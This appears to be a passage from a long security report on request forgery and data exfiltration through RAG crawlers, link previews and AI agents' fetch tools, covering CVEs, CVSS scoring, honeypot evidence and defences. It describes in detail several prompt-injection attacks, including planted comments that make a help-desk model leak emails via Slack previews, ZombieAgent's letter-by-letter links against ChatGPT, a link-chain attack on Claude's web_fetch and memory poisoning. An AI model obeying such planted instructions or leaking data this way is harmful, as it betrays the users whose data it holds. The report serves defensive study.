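These differences can decide whether a company fixes a flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0243* (2024) shows that NVD added its 8.1 score only in February 2025, a year after the flaw became public. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1509* (2026), an advisory for Python users from July 2026, still gives only the 3.7 score. A company that fixes only flaws rated 7 or higher would have ignored this one for a year, and might still be ignoring it if its scanner relies on OSV.

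A base score leaves out what matters most to a particular operator, such as which internal servers the crawler can reach and who can question the assistant. It also doesn't account for how long the leaked text stays available.

### How common are these flaws?

There is no good count of the flaws that let attackers redirect document loaders. The closest is LiLCVE, a dataset that Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) present in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*. They collected 2,888 published vulnerabilities in the 230 open-source projects that huntr lists as targets, and had five security researchers examine each one. Only 116 were related to language models. In 41 of these, the attack depends on something the model does, such as writing malicious code or choosing a tool. The other 75 are in software built around language models, but an attacker can exploit them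 without involving the model.

A crawler that follows a bad sitemap would belong with the 75. Ma and colleagues found that this group has many of the same weaknesses as ordinary software, including server-side request forgery. The 41 flaws that depend on a model are more severe, with 21 (51.2%) rated critical. How much more severe is unclear, because the paper gives two different sets of figures for the comparison. The comparison is approximate anyway, since severity ratings can differ as widely as they did for LangChain's crawler.

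LiLCVE can't show how many RAG systems are vulnerable, because it counts flaws rather than installations. It also covers projects where researchers can earn a reward for finding flaws, so people have probably examined them more closely than most other projects.

Individual products show more clearly how often the mistake comes back. Crawl4AI had four published flaws of this kind between June 16 and July 6, 2026:

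- According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-56266*, attackers could make the server send requests of their choosing through its direct crawl functions.
- The server checked the page address but not the address of the proxy that a request could name, so an attacker could send the browser's traffic through an internal machine (GitLab's *CVE-2026-53755* (2026)).
- NVD's *CVE-2026-53754 Detail* (2026) describes a blocklist that missed internal IPv4 addresses written inside IPv6 ones, much like Open WebUI's.
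- The server checked addresses for ordinary crawls but not for streaming ones, which is the flaw that returned internal pages to anyone who asked.

The server did not require a login by default, so anyone who could connect to it could attack it. An operator who kept it on a closed network faced much less risk than the scores indicate.

CrewAI has a similar history. CERT Coordination Center's *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026) reports four flaws found by Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata. CrewAI's RAG search tools fetched addresses without checking them properly, and its JSON loader would read any file on the server. The other two flaws let an attacker run code. An attacker could in principle use a single planted instruction to make an agent trigger all four flaws, if the operator had switched on its code tool.

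When the CERT Coordination Center published its note in March 2026, no complete fix existed. In May, CrewAI announced that it had added a central address check to more than 20 tools and that current releases fixed everything. But OffSeq's *CVE-2026-62240* describes a way to bypass this check that worked until version 1.15.1. The check looked up the host name once and then returned the original URL, so an attacker could still use a redirect. LangChain, praisonaiagents and Open WebUI had already made the same mistake.

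Chainlit had two high-severity flaws that could be more serious together. One was the request forgery, rated 8.3, and the other, rated 7.1, let a logged-in user read files on the server. The Hacker News explains that an attacker could read the server's environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys, and learn internal file paths from them. The attacker would then have much less to guess when attacking internal services.

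### Has anyone exploited them?

For most of these flaws, there is evidence of a working demonstration but not of a real attack. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds an exploitation status to many CVE records. "Proof of concept" means a working demonstration is public, and "none" means CISA knew of neither a demonstration nor an attack.

| Flaw | Published | CISA's entry | Date of entry |
|---|---|---|---|
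| CVE-2024-0243, LangChain's link crawler | February 24, 2024 | Proof of concept | February 26, 2024 |
| CVE-2026-2286, CrewAI's search tools | March 30, 2026 | None | April 1, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-56266, Crawl4AI's direct functions | June 22, 2026 | None | June 23, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-57573, Crawl4AI's streaming crawl | July 6, 2026 | None | July 7, 2026 |
| CVE-2026-72848, LangChain's SitemapLoader | August 20, 2026 | Proof of concept | August 21, 2026 |

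CISA made all of these entries within two days of publication, so they provide very little evidence of what happened afterwards. OffSeq, which tracks vulnerabilities, checked some of the flaws again much later. On November 5, 2026, it had no reports of anyone exploiting Crawl4AI's blocklist flaw, and its own sensors had recorded no attacks. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-57573* (2026) also lists the streaming flaw as not known to be exploited on November 18. OffSeq estimates a 0.4% chance that attackers will use either one within 30 days, but warns that a lack of evidence does not mean safety.

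Attackers have tried server-side request forgery on other AI software. Most of the evidence comes from honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to record attacks. Sysdig recorded an attacker sending ten requests to an LMDeploy honeypot in eight minutes. Six used the image loader, five to reach internal addresses and one to contact an outside service that would confirm the request had gone out. The requests began 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared on GitHub's main advisory page, but the project had published the advisory on its own page three days earlier, so the attacker may have had longer to prepare. No attack code was public at the time, but Sysdig points out that the advisory gave enough detail for someone to write it.

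GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 on honeypots imitating Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. Of these, 80,469 belonged to a campaign looking for misconfigured servers with access to commercial models. That leaves at most about 11,000 for a separate request forgery campaign, which tried to make servers contact an outside address, partly through Ollama's function for downloading models. GreyNoise thinks the people behind the request forgery campaign were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters. Their method would show that a server could be made to send a request, but not that the request would expose anything internal.

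Zenity Labs, a security research group, recorded attempts to attack LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different companies' models. The Agile Brand Guide's *Zenity Labs Reveals How Attackers are Weaponizing Enterprise AI Infrastructure* mentions attempts to steal data through a variant of an older request forgery flaw. These attacks also targeted decoys.

Attackers seem to have had more success with other methods. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers honeypots for LangChain, Ollama, LiteLLM and several other products. The attackers who got in ran commands on the server, either through a flaw in LiteLLM or by instructing an AI agent to use its command tool. Some then installed software to mine cryptocurrency. The main attack patterns Wiz describes don't include request forgery through a document loader. This makes sense for attackers who want computing power,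 because a loader can fetch pages but normally can't run a mining program.

The best evidence of an attack on a real service is still Wiz's discovery that attackers were using the document converter Pandoc to request the metadata endpoint. The case shows that attackers know document processing can be a way into a private network. None of the CVE records or honeypot reports describes a confirmed theft through a crawler that feeds a RAG index.

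Honeypots would probably miss such a theft, however, because they detect only attackers who connect to them. That works for Ollama, LMDeploy or Crawl4AI's server, but the help-desk crawler accepts no connections from outside. An attacker would leave a link on docs.example.com and wait for the crawler to collect it. The staff wiki's log would show the request, but it would appear to come from one of the company's own machines.

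## Why is automatic fetching riskier than fetching at a user's request?

An attacker who leaves a link for a nightly crawler doesn't have to persuade anyone to open it. The crawl is an automatic fetch, meaning that the system requests an address nobody asked for at that moment. If a customer pastes an address into the chat and asks the assistant to read the page, the request is a user-initiated fetch.

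Automatic fetching is usually riskier because its circumstances differ, even though the request itself can be identical. The same loader can handle both kinds of fetch, and a redirect to the staff wiki works equally well on either. The table compares the circumstances of four kinds of fetch.

| | Nightly crawl | Link preview in a messaging app | Image in the assistant's reply | Page a user asked to read |
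|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the address? | Whoever edits the sitemap or writes the links | Whoever wrote the message, possibly the model | The model, possibly on an attacker's instructions | The user, though a redirect can change it |
| Does anyone see the request? | Only someone who reads the log | People see the preview, not the request | The customer sees at most a picture | The user expects it but may not see redirects |
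| Whose access does it use? | The crawler's, inside the private network | Usually that of the messaging company's servers | The customer's browser's | Usually that of the server running the assistant |
| How often does it repeat? | Every night | About once per message | When a browser displays the reply | Once |
| Can the content change after approval? | Yes, over months or years | Nobody approved it | Nobody approved it | Yes, but there is little time for it |

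### Who chooses and who notices

In the nightly crawl, the operator chose only the sitemap's address, and other people chose the other addresses the crawler fetches. A customer who asks the assistant to read a page at least knows which page they meant. If they ask for a browser maker's instructions and get the company's on-call list, they will probably realise something is wrong. The crawler would store the list without anyone looking at it.

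AI agents that work in the background have the same problem. OpenClaw, a personal agent that people often use through messaging apps, can run on a schedule to check pending tasks and outside sources. According to *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), the agent's default instructions for these runs are to reply with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needs attention, and the user can choose not to receive even that. The user may therefore learn nothing about what the agent read.

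*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) compares background runs with searches an agent runs at a user's request. After a search, the agent will probably show where a poisoned claim came from, so the user can inspect the source and reject the claim. In a background run, the agent can save the same claim to its long-term memory without the source and later repeat it as fact.

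A document store can keep the source if the loader saves each page's address with its passages. The help-desk assistant can then cite the page the next day. But if the assistant repeats a claim from a hostile comment under the password page, the citation would point to the company's own manual, which might make a customer trust the claim more.

### Whose access the request uses

A user's request often doesn't change what the fetch can reach. Open WebUI's users submitted addresses themselves, but the platform's server fetched the pages with its own access to the internal network. The user's consent gave no protection because the user was the attacker. In this respect, a user-initiated fetch can be riskier than the nightly crawl, because the attacker can submit an internal address and read the reply immediately instead of planting a link and waiting for the crawler to fetch it.

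Requests for link previews and images usually start outside the company's network. The messaging app Slack requests previews from its own servers, and a customer's browser requests images from the customer's network, so neither can reach the company's staff wiki. Attackers are therefore unlikely to read the company's internal pages this way, but they can still use previews and images to steal private data that the model has put in the URL.

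### What repetition changes

A nightly crawl gives an attacker a new attempt every night. Suppose a DNS rebinding attack, which depends on timing, has a 5% chance of working each night. If the nights are independent and nobody notices the failures, the chance of at least one success in 30 nights is 1 − 0.95^30, or about 79%. With user-initiated fetching, the attacker would need users to request the page 30 times to get as many attempts.

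Repetition also helps defenders. When a crawler contacts the same few hosts every night, its first request to the metadata endpoint stands out. Wiz discovered the attacks that used Pandoc by looking for this kind of change. Requests from a platform that fetches whatever its users submit are much less regular.

### Previews that need no click

Slack, Telegram and similar apps automatically fetch links in messages to show each page's title and picture. Developers call this unfurling. Willison (2024) pointed out in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that unfurling gives attackers a way to steal data from a chat that includes an AI assistant.

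Suppose the software company connects its help-desk assistant to Slack so that support staff can ask it about customers' problems. Someone has planted a comment under the password page, and the crawler has stored it. The attack then takes four steps:

1. A staff member gives the assistant a customer's email address and asks how that customer can reset their password.
2. The model receives the planted comment along with the manual's text. Following the comment's instructions, it ends its reply with a link to the attacker's site and puts the email address in the link.
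3. Slack's preview software requests the link.
4. The attacker's server records the request, including the email address.

The staff member doesn't have to click the link, or even read the reply. *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps*, by the security company PromptArmor, explains that a link preview sends the same type of network request as a click. PromptArmor found that OpenClaw was exposed to this attack in its default setup with Telegram. Turning off link previews in OpenClaw's Telegram settings stopped the data from reaching PromptArmor's test site. The company believes many other combinations of agents and apps are affected, but doesn't give a count.

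NVD's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025) describes a data leak through Anthropic's Slack MCP server, a program for connecting models to Slack that Anthropic no longer supports. An agent that reads hostile text can post a link containing private data, and Slack's preview bots then request that link. VulnCheck rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0, with no user interaction needed, which fits the attack. But the score also reflects serious damage to the data and availability of other systems, while the description mentions only stolen data.

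An egress control on the assistant's machine wouldn't prevent this leak, because the assistant must be able to send messages to Slack, and the request to the attacker comes from Slack's servers. The developer who connects the assistant to Slack has to prevent it instead. Willison passes on a suggestion from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who noted that a program posting a message can tell Slack not to preview its links or media.

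With previews off, the link is still in the message, but the data leaks only if someone clicks it. This is safer because a staff member might notice a strange domain or a customer's email address at the end of the link. They are less likely to notice if the model has encoded the email address or hidden the link behind words such as "full instructions".

### Pages that change after approval

A web address that somebody has checked carefully can lead to different content a year later. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could exploit this in AI training data. Many image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, and each user had to download the images. If an image's domain had expired since the list was made, anyone could buy the domain and supply a different image.

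The researchers calculated that $60 would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million images. Domains can also expire before a dataset is released. Because collecting the data for COYO-700M took nearly a year, 0.1% of its images were on expired domains by the day it was released, and an attacker could buy those domains for less than $1,000 in total.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests for twelve months to see whether anyone still downloaded the images. They received about 15 million requests a month. Many came from other crawlers and ordinary visitors, so the researchers counted only computers whose requests closely matched one of the lists. For one dataset, this reduced the count from 2,401 computers a month to 64. The researchers answered requests with error messages instead of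 images, so they did not poison any datasets. They also checked two of the datasets for signs that someone else had used the attack and found none.

Later evidence suggests that software often keeps requesting abandoned addresses. The security company watchTowr registered about 150 abandoned Amazon storage locations that software products, governments and others had previously used, according to The Record's *Researchers warn of risks tied to abandoned cloud storage buckets*. watchTowr's *8 Million Requests Later* reports that these locations received more than 8 million requests in two months, some of them for software updates. A person usually gives up when an old link no longer works, but a program may keep trying for years.

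The help-desk crawler could run into the same problem through its allowlist. Suppose the manual refers customers to a small printer maker's setup guide, so the operator adds the printer maker's domain to the list. The company later goes out of business, its domain expires, and an attacker buys it. The crawler still accepts the domain, and the attacker now controls the page, its redirects and its DNS answers. The check-and-fetch procedure from earlier would stop the crawler from reaching the staff wiki, but the crawler would still store the attacker's text.

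Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. This works for an image that should never change, but it doesn't suit a crawler meant to pick up changes, because every correction to the manual would also change the fingerprint.

An attacker who can control a page only briefly can exploit a predictable schedule. Moderators reverse most vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but many datasets use the copies of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Carlini and colleagues found that they could predict to the minute when the copying software would reach a particular article. An edit made just before that moment stays in the copy even if a moderator soon removes it from the live page.

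A crawl that starts at midnight is equally easy to predict. An attacker can post a comment at 11:55 p.m., and if a moderator deletes it at nine the next morning, the crawler has already copied it. The assistant may repeat the comment to customers until the next crawl replaces the stored copy of the page. Carlini and colleagues suggest fetching pages in random order or holding back new content until moderators have had time to review it. For the help-desk crawler, delaying comments by a day or two would do very little harm.

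### How much a severity score counts a missing user

CVSS has a field for user interaction, so it is possible to calculate how much this one difference adds to a score. PT Security's *PT-2026-7722* (2026) gives a score of 4.1 for CVE-2026-26019, the flaw that let LangChain's JavaScript crawler follow links to lookalike hosts. The assessor marked user interaction as required. For a flaw that can cause damage beyond the vulnerable software itself, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives this formula, here with plainer names:

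```text
ease   = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction
damage = 7.52 × (loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (loss − 0.02)^15
score  = 1.08 × (ease + damage), rounded up to one decimal place
```

FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, publishes a number for every possible answer. This flaw has a loss value of 0.22, which stands for a low loss of confidentiality and no damage to data or availability. At that value, the last term of the damage formula is too small to matter. The table shows the effect of changing only the answer on user interaction.

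| | Interaction required | No interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Value for user interaction | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Ease | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.62 = 2.268 | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 3.110 |
| Damage | 7.52 × 0.191 = 1.436 | 1.436 |
| 1.08 × (ease + damage) | 4.0009 | 4.9096 |
| **Score** | **4.1** | **5.0** |

The change adds 0.9 points. Both scores fall in the medium range (4.0 to 6.9), so a company that sorts flaws by category would treat them alike.

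FIRST bases the CVSS user-interaction metric on whether another user, or a process that a user started, has to take part in the attack. A nightly crawl is ambiguous because somebody set it up, but "no interaction" seems the better description because the attacker only has to wait for the next run. Operators who disagree with the original assessor can change this answer in the CVSS environmental score to match their own systems.

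The 0.9 points reflect expert judgement about severity. FIRST's working group sorted real flaws by severity, then adjusted the formula to match its own ratings, accepting deviations of up to half a point. The group was not comparing crawlers with chat assistants, so the 0.9 points do not measure how much riskier automatic fetching is.

The field also records only whether a person has to act. A preview that happens once and a crawl that runs 365 times a year can both be rated "no interaction". A user who understood what they approved counts the same as one who clicked without reading. The score also doesn't account for a domain changing hands later.

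The score depends more on what leaks than on whether a user takes part. If the assessor had also chosen a high loss of confidentiality, the score would rise from 5.0 to 7.7. FIRST's examples of a high loss include a stolen administrator's password, so stolen cloud credentials would probably qualify.

### An experiment with hidden requests

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) tested how often a web page could make an AI agent send private data to an attacker while the agent summarised the page. They call a prompt injection indirect when the hostile instructions are in material that the user explicitly asked for. They call it implicit when the system collects the material automatically, for example by reading a page's title and description for a preview, so that the user neither requests nor sees it. They treat implicit injection as a more severe type of indirect injection.

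The researchers' agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small open model running on their own computer. The agent could send web requests, and the researchers placed a secret, such as an access key, in the model's input. In every run, the user's message was "summarize this page". The system loaded the page, which contained an instruction to send the secret to the attacker's server, and added its text to the same input.

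The researchers varied where they put the instruction (the page's title, its description, its body or the text of a link), whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction told the model to send the secret in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

In 423 of these runs (88%), the agent contacted the attacker's server, which the researchers count as a successful attack. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer looked harmless, so a safety check that read only the answer would have missed them. Redirects made almost no difference, with 210 successes in 240 runs for direct delivery and 213 in 240 for redirected delivery. Splitting the secret into four pieces made the attack less reliable, with 185 successes in 240 runs, compared with 238 in 240 for a single request.

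The researchers also ran 120 controls with harmless pages, and the agent never contacted the attacker's server, which confirms that the planted instructions caused the requests. The controls are a weak test of anything else, because the harmless pages didn't give the model the attacker's address. They don't show how often the agent would make other unnecessary requests.

It is unclear how much of the secret the split attack leaked. Lan and colleagues report Leak@k, the share of runs in which sensitive data appears in at least one of the first *k* requests. By this definition, Leak@3 can't be lower than Leak@1, because the first three requests include the first. But they report 0.263 for Leak@1 and 0.158 for Leak@3, so at least one of the figures is wrong or measures something else. They also define a completion rate, the share of runs in which all the pieces arrive, but give no value for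 it. In their worked example, the four pieces contain only 16 of the sample key's 20 characters.

A larger problem is that the experiment has no separate group of runs for user-initiated fetches, so it doesn't test the researchers' argument that automatic collection is worse. The user asked for a summary in all 480 runs, so by the paper's definition an instruction in the page's body is closer to indirect than to implicit injection. Attacks in the page's description, the only location a reader normally wouldn't see, succeeded least often, in 97 of 120 runs compared with 106 to 112 for the other locations.

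The experiment therefore better supports a different conclusion, that asking for a page gives a user little protection from instructions on it. The amount of protection depends on the model. Lan and colleagues suggest that more capable models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but in the TicketOracle experiment GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack.

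### Which defences stopped the requests

Lan and colleagues then tested defences against the simplest version of the attack, in which the agent directly loaded a page with the instruction in its body. They ran each defence 30 times.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to contact the attacker | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Security policy in the model's instructions | 20 | 20 |
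| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Policy and tags together | 17 | 17 |
| Allowlist of domains | 30 | 0 |
| "Redirect detection" | 25 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 7 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0 | 0 |
| All of them | 0 | 0 |

The allowlist had the clearest result. The agent tried to contact the attacker in every run, and the allowlist blocked every attempt. But the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was obviously not on the list, and they acknowledge that an attacker could use a redirect on a trusted site to get around the list. Their list also included an internal company host. That is harmless if the aim is to keep data from outsiders, but a planted instruction could still make the agent send a request to that host.

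The policy in the model's instructions reduced the number of successes by a third, while the tags alone had no effect. Adding the tags to the policy lowered the number of successes from 20 to 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The defence called "redirect detection" blocks numeric addresses, certain domain endings such as .xyz, and paths that contain words such as "collect" or "steal". It doesn't follow redirects or check where they lead, so its name is misleading. The attacker's domain in these runs ended in .net, which wasn't on the list, so the filter probably worked because the address had "collect" in its path. An attacker could get around it by choosing another word. The researchers tested it only on pages that the agent loaded directly, so the result provides no evidence about redirects.

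The drop in attempts under the filters is hard to explain. The filters run only when the agent tries to send a request, and the model gets no information about them before its first attempt. The number of runs with an attempt should therefore have stayed close to 30, but it fell to 25, 7 and 0.

Lan and colleagues suggest the model avoids random-looking text when the filter for it is active, which would require the model to know about the filter. For the word filter, they suggest the model sometimes rewrote the secret. But a rewritten secret should have passed the filter and reached the attacker, and none did. Either something else differed between the runs, or the researchers counted attempts inconsistently. The filter for random-looking text never had a request to block, so its perfect score doesn't show how well it works.

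### When a person approves the wrong address

Requiring a person's approval may not be enough to make automatic fetching safe. *AgentLens* describes an audit in which the coding assistant Aider requested the metadata endpoint even though it has an approval step.

Aider read the README file that passed the metadata address off as internal documentation. The user then asked it to write a function for fetching that documentation and to test the connection by fetching the address. Aider's code found the address in the message and asked the user to confirm. After the user agreed, the scraper sent the request. Neither the confirmation step nor the scraper checked whether the address was internal.

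Aider wrote a function that fetches any address it receives without checking the destination, and saved it in the project. A developer could later run that function every night, so one approved request can lead to automatic requests that nobody approves.

The audit doesn't show how often real developers would agree to such a request, because the auditing software wrote the user's messages to reach the vulnerable code. The audit confirmed only that Aider sent requests to the metadata endpoint, and the paper doesn't report any stolen credentials.

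Still, a developer might understandably agree to fetch the address, since they had just asked for that. To refuse, they would have to know that 169.254.169.254 leads to a cloud machine's credentials and not to documentation. Asking for approval more often probably wouldn't help. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), which describes a safeguard that allows automatic fetching only for addresses an independent web index has already recorded, says that frequent warnings can train people to click through them without thinking.

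### When a user's request adds protection

A user's request protects a system when the attacker needs an honest person's help and that person has a fair chance of noticing the problem. For example, the nightly crawler may follow the link in a comment under the password page simply because it is there, but few customers would copy it into the chat and ask the assistant to read it. A user also requests one page at one moment, so an attacker has little time to buy an expired domain or wait for the right DNS answer.

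Fetching only at a user's request gives no protection when the user is the attacker. If the company replaced its nightly crawl with a feature that reads any page a customer submits, planted links would matter less, but a dishonest customer could submit the staff wiki's address directly. For a public help desk, fetching on request might well be worse than the nightly crawl.

An honest user can't meaningfully approve a destination they don't see. Someone who agrees to open tips.example.net hasn't agreed to a redirect to the private address 10.0.0.8, and they can't see which IP address the DNS server will return. They also can't approve the instructions on a page before anyone has read it.

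A better confirmation step would ask the user only what the software can't determine, which is whether they meant to visit a site. The loader can refuse internal addresses without asking. Before following a redirect to a new host, it can stop and show the user that host's name.

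## Can an AI assistant be limited to addresses that are safe to fetch automatically?

A user who recognises a site's name may approve a request without noticing private data later in the address. Companies that run AI assistants have therefore written rules about which complete addresses an assistant may fetch without asking.

### How an address carries private data

When a program requests a web address, the server receives any data in that address, as in the earlier attacks through images and link previews. Websites commonly log these requests. This is often harmless. In an example from OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links*, a user asks where to buy a car nearby, and ChatGPT offers a link ending in /car_search/London. The link leads to better results, but following it also reveals to the search site that the user lives in London.

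Suppose the software company gives its help-desk assistant a tool for fetching web pages, to look up browser makers' latest instructions. An attacker posts a comment under the password page telling the model to open the attacker's site, tips.example.net, and pass on the customer's name. If the customer is called Ana, the model could do this in at least four ways.

| Where the name goes | What the model requests | Where the attacker reads it |
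|---|---|---|
| After a question mark | `tips.example.net/check?name=ana` | The web server's log |
| In the path | `tips.example.net/check/ana` | The web server's log |
| In the host name | `ana.tips.example.net` | The log of the attacker's DNS server |
| In the choice of pages | `tips.example.net/a`, then `/n`, then `/a` | The order of requests in the web server's log |

A name placed in the host part of an address leaks as soon as the software looks up the host, even if it never connects. The check-and-fetch procedure described earlier does this lookup before it tests the IP address, so only its allowlist would prevent the leak. Leaking information through the choice of which page to fetch is the hardest method to stop, because none of the addresses contains anything private.

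The attack needs private data in the model's input, hostile text, and a way to send data out. Willison argues in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that the last of these is generally the easiest to remove. Limiting which addresses an assistant can fetch is an attempt to remove it.

### Spelling out a secret with ready-made links

The security company Radware (2025) announced ShadowLeak in September, an attack that made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out private data. The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's computer and network showed no sign of them. OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT open an address only as someone had provided it, with nothing added.

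Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company's researcher Zvika Babo got around this rule:

1. The attacker emails the victim a message with instructions for the model and a list of links. There is one link for each letter, one for each digit and one for a space.
2. The victim later asks ChatGPT to do something with their Gmail account, and ChatGPT reads the message.
3. Following the instructions, the model finds some private information and converts it to lowercase.
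4. The model opens the link for the first character, then the link for the second, and so on.
5. The attacker reads the characters from the server's log.

The rule does not block these requests because the model never changes an address. Requests can arrive out of order, so Radware also made a version with numbered links, such as a0 for an "a" in the first position and a1 for an "a" in the second. This takes 36 links for each position, not counting spaces.

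Radware also found a way to make the leak permanent. OpenAI didn't let ChatGPT use its memory in a chat after reading from a connected service such as Gmail, but it did let ChatGPT use its memory first and then read from the service. A file that the victim shared could therefore add an instruction to ChatGPT's memory to open the attacker's email and follow the instructions in it before every answer.

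Babo reported the flaw on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. Radware gives the date of the fix but doesn't describe it. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data pilfering attack* (2026), ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link is in a public index or the user supplied it in the chat.

### OpenAI's rule: fetch only what is already public

OpenAI described the general form of this rule on January 28, 2026. It works as follows:

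1. A crawler scans the public web and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it without asking.
4. If not, OpenAI either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning. The warning explains that the link isn't verified and may include information from the conversation.

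The rule works even if the site is dishonest. An attacker can publish thousands of pages and wait for the crawler to record them, but they can't deliberately put Ana's name in an address without knowing it. The first three methods in the table therefore fail unless the attacker has guessed the name in advance and published a page for it.

There are exceptions in both directions. In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger writes that, as he understands it, ChatGPT treats any address in the user's own message as safe for that chat. ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to websites that have asked OpenAI not to catalogue them.

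OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls the mechanism Safe Url and extends it to searches in Deep Research and to page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Searches need it because a search tool can also send data out. Willison describes an attack on the document application Notion in which hidden text in a PDF got the agent to submit an address containing client data to its search tool, which accepted addresses as well as ordinary queries.

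OpenAI promises only that the agent won't quietly leak a user's data through the address itself. A page in the index can still contain lies or hostile instructions.

### Objections to lists of trusted sites

An operator could instead allow only well-known websites. The first of OpenAI's two objections to this is that many legitimate sites have redirects that an attacker can use, as described earlier. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes one on claude.com, the website of Anthropic's assistant, where a page forwarded visitors to any address written at the end of the link.

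Repeating the check at every redirect, as in the earlier procedure, largely answers this objection. Exact matching also helps, because a redirect link containing Ana's name would be a new address.

OpenAI's second objection to strict lists is that they produce frequent warnings, which people learn to ignore. But its own rule also produces warnings, for example when a page is too new for the crawler to have seen it. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how often this happens.

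There is some evidence that such warnings offer weak protection. Willison quotes an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers using its coding assistant, Claude Code. During each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The study concerned commands rather than links, and Anthropic used it to argue for its own automatic checker. Still, people seem unlikely to examine a long web address more carefully than a dangerous command.

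A more serious problem with trusted sites is that an attacker may be able to receive data through one of them without any redirect. Willison has collected several examples:

- Google's coding tool Antigravity had a default list that included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it.
- Salesforce's AgentForce allowed images from a domain that had expired. Security researchers registered the domain and received customer data in the addresses of image requests.
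- Anthropic's Claude Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own programming interface. Planted instructions got the agent to upload a user's files there with the attacker's access key, so the attacker could download them later.

Exact matching should have stopped the attacks on Antigravity and AgentForce, because each address contained stolen data and was therefore new. It wouldn't have stopped the attack on Claude Cowork, because the private data was in the upload, and the address for uploading files is public and the same for everyone. Restricting addresses is therefore enough only for a tool that can't upload anything.

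### Claude's rule and the links inside pages

Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, summarises Anthropic's rule for Claude's page-fetching tool, web_fetch, as allowing only exact addresses that the user entered or that Claude's search tool returned. The rule doesn't require an index of the web. If a hostile page contains instructions for Claude to add the user's recent answers to an address and open it, the software blocks the request even if the model tries to comply.

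However, the tool could also open links in pages it had already fetched. This is useful for research, since an assistant reading a manual's contents page needs to open the chapters. Willison (2025) noticed the exception when Anthropic launched the tool in September 2025 and was disappointed by it. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* warned developers that some risk remained and advised them to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data.

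In July 2026 Ayush Paul showed how to exploit the exception. He set up a website where he claimed that AI assistants had to authenticate themselves by giving their user's name. He wrote that, because of the tool's limitations, Claude would have to find the user's profile letter by letter. The page had a link for each letter, and each linked page had further links. For a user named Ana, Claude might fetch /a, then /an, then /ana. The tool accepted each address because the previous page had linked to it.

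The site showed these instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder to spot. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer, which Claude remembered from earlier conversations. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it paid no reward. It then stopped web_fetch from following links in the pages it fetches.

This fix may not apply to assistants that developers build on Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, a later edition of the documentation in Chinese, still lists addresses from earlier fetches among the sources permitted by default. Developers can use the url_sources setting to exclude these addresses and keep only search results.

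The same setting matters if the assistant can run code. By default, a web address in the output of a developer's own tool counts as permitted, even if the tool is only repeating text the model wrote. A planted instruction could therefore make the model print a web address containing Ana's email address and then fetch it. Anthropic also refuses to fetch addresses that seem to contain passwords or access keys the user or developer didn't supply, but an email address probably wouldn't trigger that check.

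A RAG system can also weaken the rule if the developer puts the customer's question and the retrieved passages in one user message, as many do. The tool accepts addresses from user messages, so it would presumably accept a link from a planted comment as if the customer had typed it. The developer can avoid this by supplying the passages as the output of a separate tool and excluding that tool in url_sources.

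### What one request can reveal

OpenAI's public-index rule doesn't stop the model from choosing among public pages, and an attacker can use that choice to leak data. The attacker needs a site with at least 36 pages in the index, which many blogs already have. Planted instructions assign a letter or digit to each page, and the model spells out the data by fetching the pages in order. The addresses can look ordinary. Rehberger described this trick in 2023, and he notes that OpenAI acknowledges it in its paper on the rule, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*.

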